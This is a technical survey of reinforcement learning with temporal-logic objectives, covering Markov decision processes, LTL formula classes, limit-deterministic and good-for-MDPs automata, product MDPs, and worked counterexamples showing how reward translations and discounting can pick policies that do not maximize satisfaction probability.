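# Reinforcement learning that maximizes the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula

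## Markov decision processes, temporal-logic formulas and the probability of satisfying them

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns how to act by trying actions and observing what follows. Usually a designer assigns a numerical reward to each step, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers working on the border with formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs and hardware, replace the reward with a temporal-logic formula. The formula specifies which behaviours count as success, for instance "visit the charger again and again and never enter the stairwell". *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) defines the problem as computing a strategy, or policy, that maximizes the probability of satisfying such an objective when the environment's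 transition probabilities are unknown. Most methods convert the formula back into rewards, which can change the objective unnoticed. It is therefore an open question for each method whether the learned policy satisfies the formula with the probability that the theorems seem to imply, and answering it requires exact definitions.

### States, actions, labels and runs

As an example, a delivery robot moves on a three-by-three grid of cells. At each step it chooses north, south, east or west. Its wheels can slip, so it moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slides to the left or right of that direction with probability 0.1 each. If a wall blocks the move, the robot stays in its cell.

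This is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states S (here, the cells), a set of actions A, a starting state s₀, and a function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability of landing in s′ after taking action a in s. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached its cell. If battery level affects the wheels, the designer has to include it in the state.

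A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions that the MDP allows. Infinite runs simplify the definitions, although real robots stop. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) adds a self-loop to every state without actions, so that every finite path extends to an infinite one.

Formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are basic facts such as "charger" or "stairwell", rather than from cells. A labelling function L assigns to each state the set of propositions true there. A run thus produces an infinite sequence of labels, and whether it satisfies the formula depends only on this sequence. A designer can therefore reuse "never enter the stairwell" on another floor with different cells, provided that someone supplies the labels.

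A policy is a rule for choosing the next action. In its most general form, it maps the history so far to a probability distribution over actions; a memoryless policy depends only on the current state. Memoryless policies suffice for discounted reward (defined below), but Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) point out in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that they generally do not suffice for temporal-logic objectives.

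A small example shows why. Suppose the robot's moves always succeed and it starts in a corridor cell with the mailroom to the west and the charger to the east. The mailroom opens only onto the corridor, and a robot that docks at the charger stays docked. The task is to visit both. A policy that always goes west from the corridor never reaches the charger, and one that always goes east never reaches the mailroom. A memoryless policy that goes west with probability p < 1 succeeds exactly when its first move is west, so its success probability is p. At p = 1 the robot never reaches the charger, and the success probability drops to zero. With one bit of memory, recording whether it has visited the mailroom, the robot can succeed with certainty. Most algorithms in this area get such memory from an automaton that runs alongside the environment.

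### The formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for properties of infinite sequences, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. It builds formulas from atomic propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four temporal operators:

- X a, "next": a holds at the next step. X corridor is true if the robot's second cell is the corridor.
- F a, "eventually": a holds now or at some later step. F charger is true if the robot reaches the charger at least once.
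- G a, "always": a holds now and at every later step. G ¬stairwell is true if the robot never enters the stairwell.
- a U b, "until": b holds at some step, and a holds at every step before that. ¬charger U mailroom is true if the robot reaches the mailroom without having touched the charger first.

The formula a U b is stricter than "a until b" in English, because b has to happen. X and U are enough to define the other operators, since F a abbreviates "true U a" and G a abbreviates ¬F¬a, meaning "a never fails".

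The operators can be nested, and two nestings are common. GF charger means that at every step a visit to the charger is still to come, so the robot visits the charger infinitely often. FG charger means that from some step on the robot is always at the charger. A robot that shuttles between charger and corridor forever satisfies GF charger but violates FG charger. The running example becomes GF charger ∧ G ¬stairwell. Yang and colleagues also write textbook control problems as formulas: Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, is G up; Mountain-Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, is F goal; and swinging up a pendulum is FG up.

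LTL cannot express every property of infinite sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. A standard example is the requirement that the robot be at the charger at every even-numbered step, with no constraint on odd-numbered steps. Objectives in this wider class are called omega-regular, and much of the theory holds for all of them.

### The probability of a set of infinite runs

Under a fixed policy, the run is random, and the policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that the run satisfies the formula. Adding up the probabilities of the individual satisfying runs does not generally give this value, because a single infinite run typically has probability zero.

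*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard way to define the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. The cylinder of a finite run is the set of all infinite runs that begin with it. Its probability is the product, over the steps of the finite run, of the probability that the policy chooses the action and the probability that the environment then moves to the next state. These values determine a unique probability for every set that can be built from cylinders by countable unions, intersections and complements, including the set of runs that satisfy the formula. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that follow temporal-logic instructions, equivalently defines the probability as the expected value of a variable that is 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not.

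An example with two states, the hall and the stairwell, is small enough to calculate by hand. In the hall, the robot can park, which keeps it there with probability 1, or patrol, which keeps it there with probability 0.99 and moves it to the stairwell with probability 0.01. The robot cannot leave the stairwell. The formula is G ¬stairwell.

A robot that always parks satisfies the formula with probability 1. If the robot always patrols, the only run that satisfies the formula is the one that stays in the hall forever. For every n, this run lies in the cylinder "still in the hall after n steps", which has probability 0.99ⁿ. That is about 0.90 for ten steps, 0.37 for a hundred and 0.00004 for a thousand. The run's probability is at most 0.99ⁿ for every n, so it is zero. A robot that patrols for ten steps and then parks satisfies the formula with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. Its policy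 needs memory to count the steps.

A patrolling robot falls "almost surely", meaning with probability one, although a run without a fall remains possible. The size of the risk hardly matters, because the patrolling policy scores zero whether the risk is 0.01 or one in a million, and scores 1 only if the risk is exactly zero. A thousand uneventful patrols give a learner little evidence about whether the risk is one in a million or zero. A robot that stays parked satisfies the safety formula, so such a formula is seldom used alone; adding GF charger rules out a robot that sits in the hall.

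### Formulas that a finite run can settle

Some formulas don't have this problem. For example, the first two labels are enough to decide a ∧ Xa, which means "a holds for the first two steps". Following a classification by Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, Yang and colleagues call a formula finitary if there is a horizon H such that any two sequences that agree on their first H labels either both satisfy the formula or both violate it. All other formulas are infinite-horizon, and they differ in what a finite observation can establish.

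| Formula | Class | Can a finite beginning prove success? | Can it prove failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ∧ Xa | finitary | yes, after two labels | yes, within two labels |
| F a | guarantee | yes, once a occurs | no |
| G a | safety | no | yes, once a fails |
| GF a | recurrence | no | no |
| FG a | persistence | no | no |

The finitary formulas are exactly those that are both guarantee and safety formulas. Combining formulas from different classes can give a formula in a more general class. For example, F a ∧ G b is an obligation formula, and GF a ∧ FG b is a reactivity formula, the most general of the seven classes. The running example, GF charger ∧ G ¬stairwell, is a recurrence formula because every safety formula is also a recurrence formula. Finitary objectives can be clumsy to write, since "a holds for 100 steps" takes a conjunction of a hundred terms in LTL.

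The classes describe formulas over all possible sequences, regardless of the environment. In a particular environment, a run may be certain to fail much earlier than the formula alone would show. Once the robot lies at the bottom of the stairs, F charger can no longer be satisfied, because no action leads out of the stairwell, but a learner does not know this at the start. Yang and colleagues use this gap to prove that no algorithm can give a certain kind of sample guarantee for any formula outside the finitary class.

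Many tasks end, and these can be specified in LTL over finite traces (LTLf), which has the same syntax as LTL but a different meaning. De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that GF a and FG a, which differ on infinite runs, are equivalent on finite traces. Both mean that a holds at the last step. GF a requires that, from every step, a holds at that step or a later one. The last step has no later one, so a must hold there, and this also satisfies the requirement for every earlier step. Other formulas still express more than a condition on the last step. For example, G(request → F delivery) says that every request is met by a delivery at the same step or later in the trace.

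The advantage of LTLf is that a trace can be checked against the formula at the end of every episode. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) averages these yes-or-no outcomes to estimate the satisfaction probability. This doesn't work for GF charger, because no episode is long enough to show whether the formula is satisfied.

### Learning from samples

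If P is known, planning algorithms can compute the maximum satisfaction probability of a finite MDP exactly. In reinforcement learning, P is initially unknown. In the setting of Alur and colleagues, the learner knows the states, the actions and the starting state, and can use two operations. Reset puts the system back in the starting state, and step takes an action and returns a next state drawn from P. Either a simulator or the physical robot can provide these operations.

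The usual objective is the expected discounted reward, the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is a number below one. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Q-learning keeps a table Q(s, a) that estimates the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each observed step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. For example, if the entry is 0.5, the reward is 0, the best entry in the next state is 1, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1, then the target is 0.99 and the entry moves to 0.549. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. Christopher Watkins and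 Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and α shrinks on a suitable schedule. Their result doesn't show how close the table is to those values after a given number of steps.

Q-learning is model-free, meaning that it never estimates the transition probabilities P. A model-based learner first estimates P from its samples, then plans as though the estimates were correct. Model-free methods are easier to combine with neural networks, which replace the table when there are too many states to list. A model-based learner can compute a satisfaction probability from its estimated model, but the two-state example shows that a tiny error in the model can make the answer very wrong.

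### Why a formula, and why its probability is a separate goal

*RDA* (2026) describes writing rewards by hand as slow, brittle and dominated by trial and error, because one number per step has to encode several competing aims. It instead has a vision-language model propose rewards and revise them after observing the resulting failures. This may well save labour, but success then depends on the model's visual judgement.

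Alur and colleagues give three reasons for preferring a logical specification. First, logic can directly express requirements on whole behaviours, such as "always avoid obstacles and reach the targets in this order". Second, the specification is separate from the training signal, so a third party can check the finished policy against it. Third, the learner has the formula in advance, whereas it discovers rewards only through experience, so it can use the formula's structure to learn faster. The independent check seems the most important reason, because a hand-written reward comes with no separate standard for detecting that it was the wrong reward. However, a robot that takes ten thousand steps to reach the charger satisfies F charger as fully as one that takes ten, and even a correct formula is useless if the labels are wrong.

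Giving the agent one unit of reward each time it does what the formula requires it to repeat, such as visiting the charger, can lead a standard algorithm to a policy that does not maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. Hahn and colleagues compare two policies. The first makes this kind of progress once every ten steps. With probability 0.5 the second makes it at every step, and otherwise it never does. For GF charger, the first policy has satisfaction probability 1 and the second 0.5. But an agent that maximizes reward learns the second, because its expected reward is higher. It averages 0.5 per step in the long run against 0.1 for the first, and with a discount factor of 0.99 it collects about 50 units against about 10.

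Even when each run is scored by how well it satisfies the specification, the policy with the best expected score in a random environment may not be the one most likely to succeed. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges this about its robustness score, which is positive when a run meets the specification with some margin and zero or negative when the run violates it. For example, a policy that succeeds with margin 1 in nine runs out of ten and narrowly fails in the tenth has an expected score of about 0.9, while a policy that always succeeds with margin 0.2 has an expected score of only 0.2. The expected score does give a lower bound on the satisfaction probability, which is at least the expected score divided by the largest attainable score. If the largest score is 1, this bound is 0.2 for the second policy, even though it always succeeds.

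## Combining the environment with an automaton for the formula

The robot that had to visit both the mailroom and the charger needed one bit of memory, and the task determined what that bit had to record. For an arbitrary formula, the memory is the state of an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads one label at each step of the robot's run and updates its state. The state records whatever about the past still matters for satisfying the formula.

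The automaton's states often correspond to what remains to be done. Sickert, Esparza and colleagues compute this remaining task with rewriting rules in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*. F a becomes "true" if the next label contains a, and otherwise stays unchanged. G a becomes "false" if the next label does not contain a, and otherwise stays unchanged. The rules rewrite each half of a conjunction or disjunction separately. For F mailroom ∧ F charger, they give four states: both visits outstanding, only the mailroom outstanding, only the charger outstanding, and nothing outstanding.

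The formula GF charger is harder to handle because it requires the robot to visit the charger infinitely often. No step changes this remaining task, so no automaton state can mean "finished". The automaton therefore needs a rule for judging an infinite run as a whole.

### Büchi and Rabin acceptance

The Büchi condition marks some of the automaton's transitions as accepting, and a run succeeds if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The automaton for GF charger needs only one state, with an accepting loop for labels that contain "charger" and an ordinary loop for all other labels. The running example, GF charger ∧ G ¬stairwell, needs a second state, a sink with no accepting transitions that the automaton enters on reading "stairwell" and never leaves.

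Both automata are deterministic, meaning that the current state and the next label determine the next state. No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy FG a. Suppose one did. A sequence with a at every step satisfies FG a, so the automaton takes an accepting transition after some number of steps. If a is then absent for one step and holds at every step afterward, the sequence still satisfies FG a, so the automaton takes another accepting transition some time after the interruption. A second interruption can be inserted after that transition, and so on forever. Because the automaton is deterministic, changing later labels does not change the transitions it has already taken. The resulting sequence therefore produces infinitely many accepting transitions, so the automaton accepts it even though a is absent infinitely often, which violates FG a.

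A Rabin condition can express FG a. It consists of pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions, and a run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it takes transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often. For FG a, one state and one pair are enough, with the loop for labels without a in B and the loop for labels with a in G. Hahn and colleagues note that every omega-regular objective has a deterministic Rabin automaton, but they avoid these automata in learning because rewards based on the Rabin pairs can lead the learner to the wrong policy, as the next section explains.

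### Jumping at the right moment

The alternative is to keep the Büchi condition and give up some determinism. A nondeterministic automaton may offer several next states for the same label, and it accepts a sequence if at least one way of choosing among them gives a successful run. For FG a, three states are enough:

- A waiting state loops on every label, and none of its loops is accepting.
- A checking state loops while a holds, and each of these loops is accepting.
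- A sink catches any run that is in the checking state when a fails.

The automaton can jump from waiting to checking at any time without reading a label. If a fails for the last time at step 39, a jump at step 40 or later succeeds, while an earlier jump ends in the sink. If a fails infinitely often, every jump ends in the sink.

The automaton for the formula is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), whose states split into an initial part and a final part. All accepting transitions lie in the final part, no transition leads out of it, and each state in it has at most one successor for each label. Any nondeterministic choice therefore comes before the first accepting transition. LDBAs can express every omega-regular objective.

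For more complicated formulas, there are several possible jumps. In the construction of Sickert and colleagues, each jump is a guess that a particular set of subformulas of the form Gψ holds from then on, and the final part of the automaton checks the guess. If ψ contains F, as in G(request → F delivery), the check has to cover an endless stream of requests. The automaton tracks one batch of obligations and holds back those that arrive in the meantime. When it has cleared the current batch, it takes an accepting transition and starts on the waiting batch. If it clears infinitely many batches, every request has been met.

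### The product MDP

To learn with such an automaton, the agent runs it alongside the environment. The product MDP has a state (s, q) for every environment state s and automaton state q. When the agent takes an action a in (s, q), the automaton reads the label of s and moves to its next state q′. The product moves to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′), the probability that the environment moves from s to s′ under a. A product transition is accepting if its automaton transition is accepting.

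Each jump becomes an extra action that, with probability 1, changes q and leaves s unchanged, so the robot does not move. The agent has to learn when to jump just as it learns where to drive.

Consider the formula FG charger in a building with four places. From the hall, the robot can go north or south. Going north leads to a wall charger with probability 0.8 and to a stairwell with probability 0.2, and the robot can never leave either one. Going south always leads to a charging mat, where at each step the robot stays with probability 0.9 and slides back into the hall with probability 0.1. The wall charger and the mat are both labeled "charger". The robot almost surely slides off the mat each time it goes there, so its best plan is to go north at some point, which gives the maximum satisfaction probability of 0.8.

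The product has 4 × 3 = 12 states and starts in (hall, waiting). If the robot goes north, reaches the wall charger and then jumps, it takes accepting transitions forever. If it jumps in the hall, the next label lacks "charger" and the automaton enters the sink. If it jumps on the mat, it takes ten accepting transitions on average before it slides into the hall, and then the automaton enters the sink.

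### Accepting end components

An end component is a set of states, together with a choice of allowed actions in each, that satisfies two requirements. No allowed action can lead out of the set, and the agent can get from every state in the set to every other using allowed actions. The end component is accepting if it contains an accepting transition. In the example, four candidates show how the requirements work:

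| Product states | Actions | End component? | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (wall charger, checking) | stay | yes | yes |
| (wall charger, waiting) | stay | yes | no |
| (hall, waiting), (mat, waiting) | south, stay | yes | no |
| (mat, checking) | stay | no, the robot may slide out | – |

Once a run is in an end component, the agent can keep it there and repeat every allowed action infinitely often with probability 1, for instance by choosing among the allowed actions at random. If the end component is accepting, the run then satisfies the product's Büchi condition. Conversely, under any policy, the states and actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. If the run is successful, it repeats some accepting transition infinitely often, so this end component is accepting. The maximum probability of satisfying the Büchi condition therefore equals the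 maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. This is the central theorem of the construction, and it follows from two facts about end components that go back to Luca de Alfaro's 1998 thesis.

*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) states the theorem that a memoryless, deterministic policy on the product attains the maximum probability of satisfying the formula. In the original environment, this policy uses the automaton's state as its memory. The theorem replaces a question about infinite behaviour with one about reaching a set of states.

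### Solving the problem when the model is known

If P is known, the theorem gives an algorithm, which Sickert and colleagues describe in four steps: build the product, find its maximal end components (those not contained in a larger one), keep the accepting ones, and compute the maximum probability of reaching them. To find the maximal end components, the algorithm splits the product into groups of mutually reachable states, deletes every action that can leave its group, and repeats until nothing changes.

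The last step assigns a value V to each product state. States in accepting end components have V = 1. In states from which the agent cannot reach one, V = 0. Elsewhere V is the largest expected value of the next state over the available actions. In the example, V(wall charger, waiting) is 1, because the agent can jump, and jumping in the hall or on the mat is worth 0. This leaves two equations:

V(hall, waiting) = max(0.8, V(mat, waiting))

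V(mat, waiting) = 0.9 · V(mat, waiting) + 0.1 · V(hall, waiting)

The second equation holds whenever the two values are equal. Setting both to 0.8 solves the equations, but so does setting both to 0.9 or to 1, because the equations don't rule out credit for moving between hall and mat forever without succeeding. The correct answer is the smallest solution, 0.8. Value iteration starts from zero everywhere outside the accepting end components, applies the equations repeatedly, and converges to this solution. The whole computation takes time polynomial in the size of the product.

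The search for end components depends only on which transitions have non-zero probability, so even a tiny risk matters here as much as it did for the patrolling robot. If the wall charger ejected the robot into the hall one time in a million, (wall charger, checking) would no longer be an end component, and the maximum satisfaction probability would fall from 0.8 to 0.

### When nondeterminism lowers the probability

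The theorem concerns the product's Büchi condition, but the original question is about the formula. With a deterministic automaton, the maximum probabilities of satisfying the two are equal. With a nondeterministic automaton, the product's maximum cannot be higher than the formula's, because only sequences that satisfy the formula have accepting runs. It can be lower, because the agent must make the automaton's choices knowing only the past. The automaton accepts a sequence if any series of choices works, and finding that series may require seeing the whole sequence in advance.

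Hahn and colleagues illustrate this with an automaton that accepts every sequence of heads and tails. The automaton must predict each symbol before reading it, and a wrong prediction leaves it with no transition to take. If a fair coin produces the symbols, the true probability of acceptance is 1. But the agent predicts n tosses correctly with probability 0.5ⁿ, so the best probability of acceptance in the product is 0.

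Restricting an automaton's choices to an initial part does not always make the product give the correct probability. *On Good-for-MDPs Automata* (Schewe, Tang and Zhanabekova, 2022) gives an automaton whose only choice comes at the first step, which makes it an LDBA. The environment then settles into one of two continuations, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and each choice suits only one of them. The true probability of satisfying the formula is 1, but the agent has to choose before it knows which continuation will occur, so the maximum probability in the product is 2/3. Sickert and colleagues warn that arbitrary LDBAs are not sufficient for computing exact probabilities.

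Their own LDBAs avoid the problem because the agent can always postpone the jump without lowering the probability of satisfying the formula. Under a fixed policy with finite memory, the run almost surely enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it visits each of them infinitely often. Inside this set, each subformula Gψ either already holds with probability 1 or will never hold. The agent can therefore wait until the run reaches this set and then make the jump that matches the subformulas that hold.

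### Good-for-MDPs automata

Hahn and colleagues call an automaton good for MDPs if, for every finite MDP, the maximum probability of acceptance in the product equals the maximum probability that the label sequence belongs to the automaton's language. The definition covers deterministic automata and LDBAs such as those of Sickert and colleagues. It also covers some automata that keep making nondeterministic choices forever.

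Such choices can be harmless because, as Schewe and colleagues explain, a run in an MDP almost surely enters an end component and stays there. The same situations then recur forever, so an automaton that chose badly can try again. An opponent in a game could exploit every bad choice, so a later section treats games separately.

Automata that can always choose correctly from the past alone, even against an opponent, are called history-deterministic or good for games. Abu Radi, Kupferman and Leshkowitz (2023), in *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism*, point out that Büchi automata of this kind can express no more than deterministic ones. They therefore cannot express FG a, but good-for-MDPs Büchi automata can express every omega-regular objective. Schewe and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given automaton is good for MDPs is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with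 polynomial memory, and give an exponential-time algorithm.

### The size of the automaton

An environment with N states and an automaton with m states give a product with up to N · m states. Sickert and Křetínský write in *MoChiBA* that the size of the product is the limiting factor in exact analysis. A learner that keeps a table needs an entry for each pair of product state and action it encounters.

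The automaton can be very large. If a formula has n subformulas that matter for the rewriting rules, each remaining task is a Boolean combination of them, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) such combinations up to equivalence, which is 256 for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5. Sickert and colleagues prove that their LDBAs are at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula. They also give formulas of length proportional to n² for which every LDBA has at least 2^(2ⁿ) states, so no translation can always do better. Esparza, Křetínský and Sickert (2018), in *One Theorem to Rule Them All*, achieve the optimal bound for Rabin automata and LDBAs with a single construction. They also translate LTL into unrestricted nondeterministic Büchi automata, which are at most singly exponential in size but need not be good for MDPs. Building a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton also takes doubly exponential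 time in the worst case.

Typical formulas are far from this limit. Sickert and colleagues compared their translation with tools that produce deterministic Rabin automata. Their LDBAs were much smaller for particular families of formulas but only modestly smaller overall. For a conjunction of three fairness constraints, each of the form GF a ∨ FG b, their LDBA had 9 states and the Rabin automaton from the tool Rabinizer had 198, while another tool ran out of time or memory. On a collection of 359 formulas, mostly from earlier papers, the LDBAs had 9,518 states in total and Rabinizer's automata had 10,616, with two failures each. Some of the small LDBAs have several sets of accepting transitions and require a run to visit each set infinitely often. The section on faster learning discusses this variant. Kini and Viswanathan later reported still smaller automata from a different translation.

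Dropping the LDBA format can save states, though not reliably. Hahn and colleagues used SPOT, a general-purpose tool, to translate 1,000 random formulas into Büchi automata. The result was deterministic for 315 formulas, and for another 115 they could prove that it was good for MDPs. The remaining 570 stayed undecided, 69 of them because of a timeout. For the 115, SPOT's automata averaged about 15 states, against about 46 for LDBAs from a specialised tool. But a few very large LDBAs dominate these averages, and SPOT's automaton was smaller for only about a quarter of the formulas.

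### Which automaton is easiest to learn with

An algorithm that knows the model can work backwards from the accepting end components to find the right jump, however many jumps there are, but a learner has to find it by trial and error. If success requires five correct choices in a row and each choice has two options, random exploration gets all five right once in 32 attempts on average. With eight options per choice, it does so once in 32,768.

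Hahn and colleagues therefore construct "slim" automata, which are good for MDPs and have at most two successors to choose from at each step. In one of their tests, the agent found the optimal policy with a slim automaton of 275 states but failed with an LDBA of only 7 states under the same learning settings. A larger automaton can therefore be better for learning if it has fewer choices.

The timing of the choices also matters. In another test, the agent removes chocolates from five boxes of twelve, and the objective is that the number left is eventually always odd. Each removal switches the number between odd and even, so an odd number means little before the agent starts drawing from an empty box. A standard LDBA with three states allows the jump as soon as the number is odd, and most early jumps end in failure. The slim automaton has four states and allows the jump only after two odd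 readings in a row. The agent learned reliably only with the slim automaton.

A third property is whether the agent can recover from a wrong choice. For FG x ∨ GF y, a typical LDBA makes the agent commit irrevocably to one half of the formula. Hahn and colleagues constructed by hand a good-for-MDPs automaton that lets the agent try for FG x repeatedly, fail, and still succeed through GF y. They compared it with an LDBA and a slim automaton on a cart-pole task, and concluded from the learning curves that the choice of automaton matters. However, each curve averages only three runs, and they had no general method for constructing automata that allow this recovery.

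## How simple rewards select the wrong policy

Each state of the product MDP records how far the task has progressed, but an algorithm such as Q-learning also needs a reward at each step. The obvious approach is to base rewards on the automaton's acceptance condition, giving a positive reward for transitions that must occur infinitely often and a negative reward for transitions that may occur only finitely often.

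### One reward function for each Rabin pair

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) applied this idea to deterministic Rabin automata. A run satisfies a pair (B, G) if it visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. Each pair has its own reward function, which is positive in G, negative in B and zero elsewhere. The agent learns one policy per reward function, and a graph search then checks whether any of these policies satisfies the formula with probability 1.

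They claimed to have proved that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then there is a pair for which every reward-maximizing policy does too, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to one. They conjectured that even when no policy is certain to succeed, suitable weights would still give the policy most likely to satisfy the formula.

Hahn and colleagues refuted the theorem with a two-by-two grid. The robot starts in one corner. The other cell in its row has the label g₀, the other cell in its column has the label g₁, and the opposite corner has the label b. The action "rest" keeps the robot in place. The action "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The formula (FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁) ∧ G ¬b requires the robot to settle in the g₀ cell or the g₁ cell and never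 enter the b cell. The robot satisfies it with probability 1 by choosing "go" once and then "rest" forever.

Neither reward function leads to this policy. Under the rewards for g₀, an agent that stays in the g₁ cell is penalized forever, so it moves again, returning to the start with probability 1 − p and entering the forbidden corner with probability p. The probability V of ending up in the g₀ cell therefore satisfies V = p + (1 − p)² · V, which gives V = 1/(2 − p). Similarly, the rewards for g₁ lead to a policy that succeeds with probability 1/(1 + p). At p = 0.5, both policies succeed with probability 2/3.

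The mistake is in a proposition that Sadigh and colleagues stated without proof, that if a policy succeeds with probability 1, a single pair accepts wherever the policy settles. But the Rabin condition applies to each run separately, and here one pair accepts some runs and the other pair accepts the rest. The final graph search would correctly find that neither learned policy is certain to succeed, but a designer who trusted the theorem would wrongly conclude that no policy is. Their two case studies, a robot on a five-by-five grid and a pair of traffic signals, could not have exposed the problem because each automaton had only one pair.

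An LDBA has no pairs to choose from in advance, so the robot can move, see which cell it has reached, and then make the jump that fits that cell.

### One unit for every accepting transition

A Büchi condition only gives transitions to seek, not to avoid, so the simplest reward is one unit per accepting transition. The second counterexample of Hahn and colleagues shows that this reward can favour a policy that makes frequent progress over one that is certain to succeed, even with a single Rabin pair and a two-state deterministic automaton. The formula G ¬b ∧ GF g has the same form as the running example of the charger and the stairwell. One action at the start leads to certain success and another is a gamble. When the gamble's probability p is above 1/2, the policy with the highest average reward takes the gamble.

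The delivery robot earns one unit of reward for each accepting transition. It can shuttle safely between the corridor and a charger, which gives one accepting transition every two steps and an average reward of 0.5. Or it can take a ramp. With probability p it reaches a dock where it can stay and collect one unit per step, and otherwise it falls into the stairwell and collects nothing. The ramp's average reward is p, so an agent that maximizes average reward takes the ramp whenever p is above 0.5. At p = 0.6 it fails in 40% of runs, although it could have succeeded in all of them by shuttling.

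The proof by Sadigh and colleagues misses this case because it compares the policies at a state where the failing policy is already stuck. Every policy earns the same reward in the stairwell, so comparing them there doesn't show which choice earns more at the top of the ramp.

A designer could put the stairwell into the set B, so that each step there gives a reward of −R. The ramp then earns p − (1 − p)R per step on average, and a large enough R makes the agent avoid it. If p = 0.99, R has to be above 49. But suppose that in a second building the only route to a charger succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in the stairwell. The robot can instead sit in the hall, which earns nothing and never satisfies GF charger. The route earns 0.9 − 0.1R on average, so for any R above 9 the agent stays in the hall, and its satisfaction probability is 0 instead of 0.9.

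If a coin toss decides which building the robot starts in, the penalty would have to be both above 49 and below 9. So no weighting gives the best policy when the discount factor is near one, which also contradicts the conjecture. The documentation of Mungojerrie, a software tool that Hahn and colleagues built for learning with omega-regular objectives, lists the 2014 scheme with a note that it "may produce incorrect results".

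### A discounted reward for reaching a goal

The formula F goal seems to avoid these difficulties because the agent has to succeed only once. The usual reward is 1 on arrival at the goal and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward then equals the probability of reaching the goal, but if rewards are discounted, it also depends on how long the agent takes.

Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of rewards removes this dependence. They define an optimality-preserving translation as a procedure that constructs a reward from the states, actions, starting state, labels and formula, without access to the transition probabilities. Whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the reward must also be optimal for the formula. Their Theorem 1 states that no such translation to discounted reward exists when the formula is to reach a goal.

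The proof uses an environment with two choices. The first leads to the goal with some probability and otherwise to a dead end. The second leads to a waiting state, which the agent leaves for the goal with some probability at each step. Suppose that one reward function, with rewards between 0 and 1, and one discount factor selected the right policy for all values of these probabilities. If the first choice always leads to the goal and the agent can never leave the waiting state, only the first choice is optimal for the formula. Its discounted reward must therefore exceed that of waiting forever by some gap ε.

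Because of the discount, all rewards after some step t add up to at most ε/2. Suppose the agent leaves the waiting state with a probability so small that it is almost certainly still there at step t. The second choice then earns at most about ε/2 more than waiting forever did, so the first choice still earns more, even if its chance of success drops slightly below 1. But the second choice now reaches the goal with probability 1, so maximizing the reward selects the wrong policy.

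Giving the reward function memory does not help, because the proof applies however the reward depends on the past. The result also holds for safety formulas.

A numerical version shows how large the effect can be. Action A reaches the goal at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails forever. Action B moves to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability q at each step. B succeeds with probability 1, after 1/q steps of waiting on average. A is worth 0.5 for any discount factor γ. The value of B is the sum, over the possible arrival steps k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, of γᵏ times the probability q(1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹ of arriving at that step:

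value of B = γq / (1 − γ + γq)

This is above 0.5 exactly when γ is above 1/(1 + q).

| q | Average wait | B's value at γ = 0.99 | B's value at γ = 0.999 | B beats A when γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.9524 |
| 0.005 | 200 steps | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.9950 |
| 0.0005 | 2,000 steps | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.9995 |

At q = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, an agent that learns perfectly chooses A and fails half the time. Raising γ to 0.999 corrects the choice, but the agent chooses A again if q is 0.0005. For every γ below 1, a small enough q leads to the wrong choice, and the learner does not know q when the designer sets γ.

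The discounted value is also a probability, but of reaching the goal before a random deadline. Before each step after the first, the run ends with probability 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99 the agent has 100 steps on average. B's value of 0.33 is its probability of reaching the goal before the run ends. A designer with a real deadline might want to maximize this probability, but F goal contains no deadline.

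Multiplying the reward by a positive constant does not change which policy the agent prefers, because it scales both values by the same factor. A penalty of one unit for failing fixes this case by lowering A's value to 0. But if A succeeds with probability 0.9, its value with the penalty is 0.8, and the agent again prefers it to B, which is certain to succeed.

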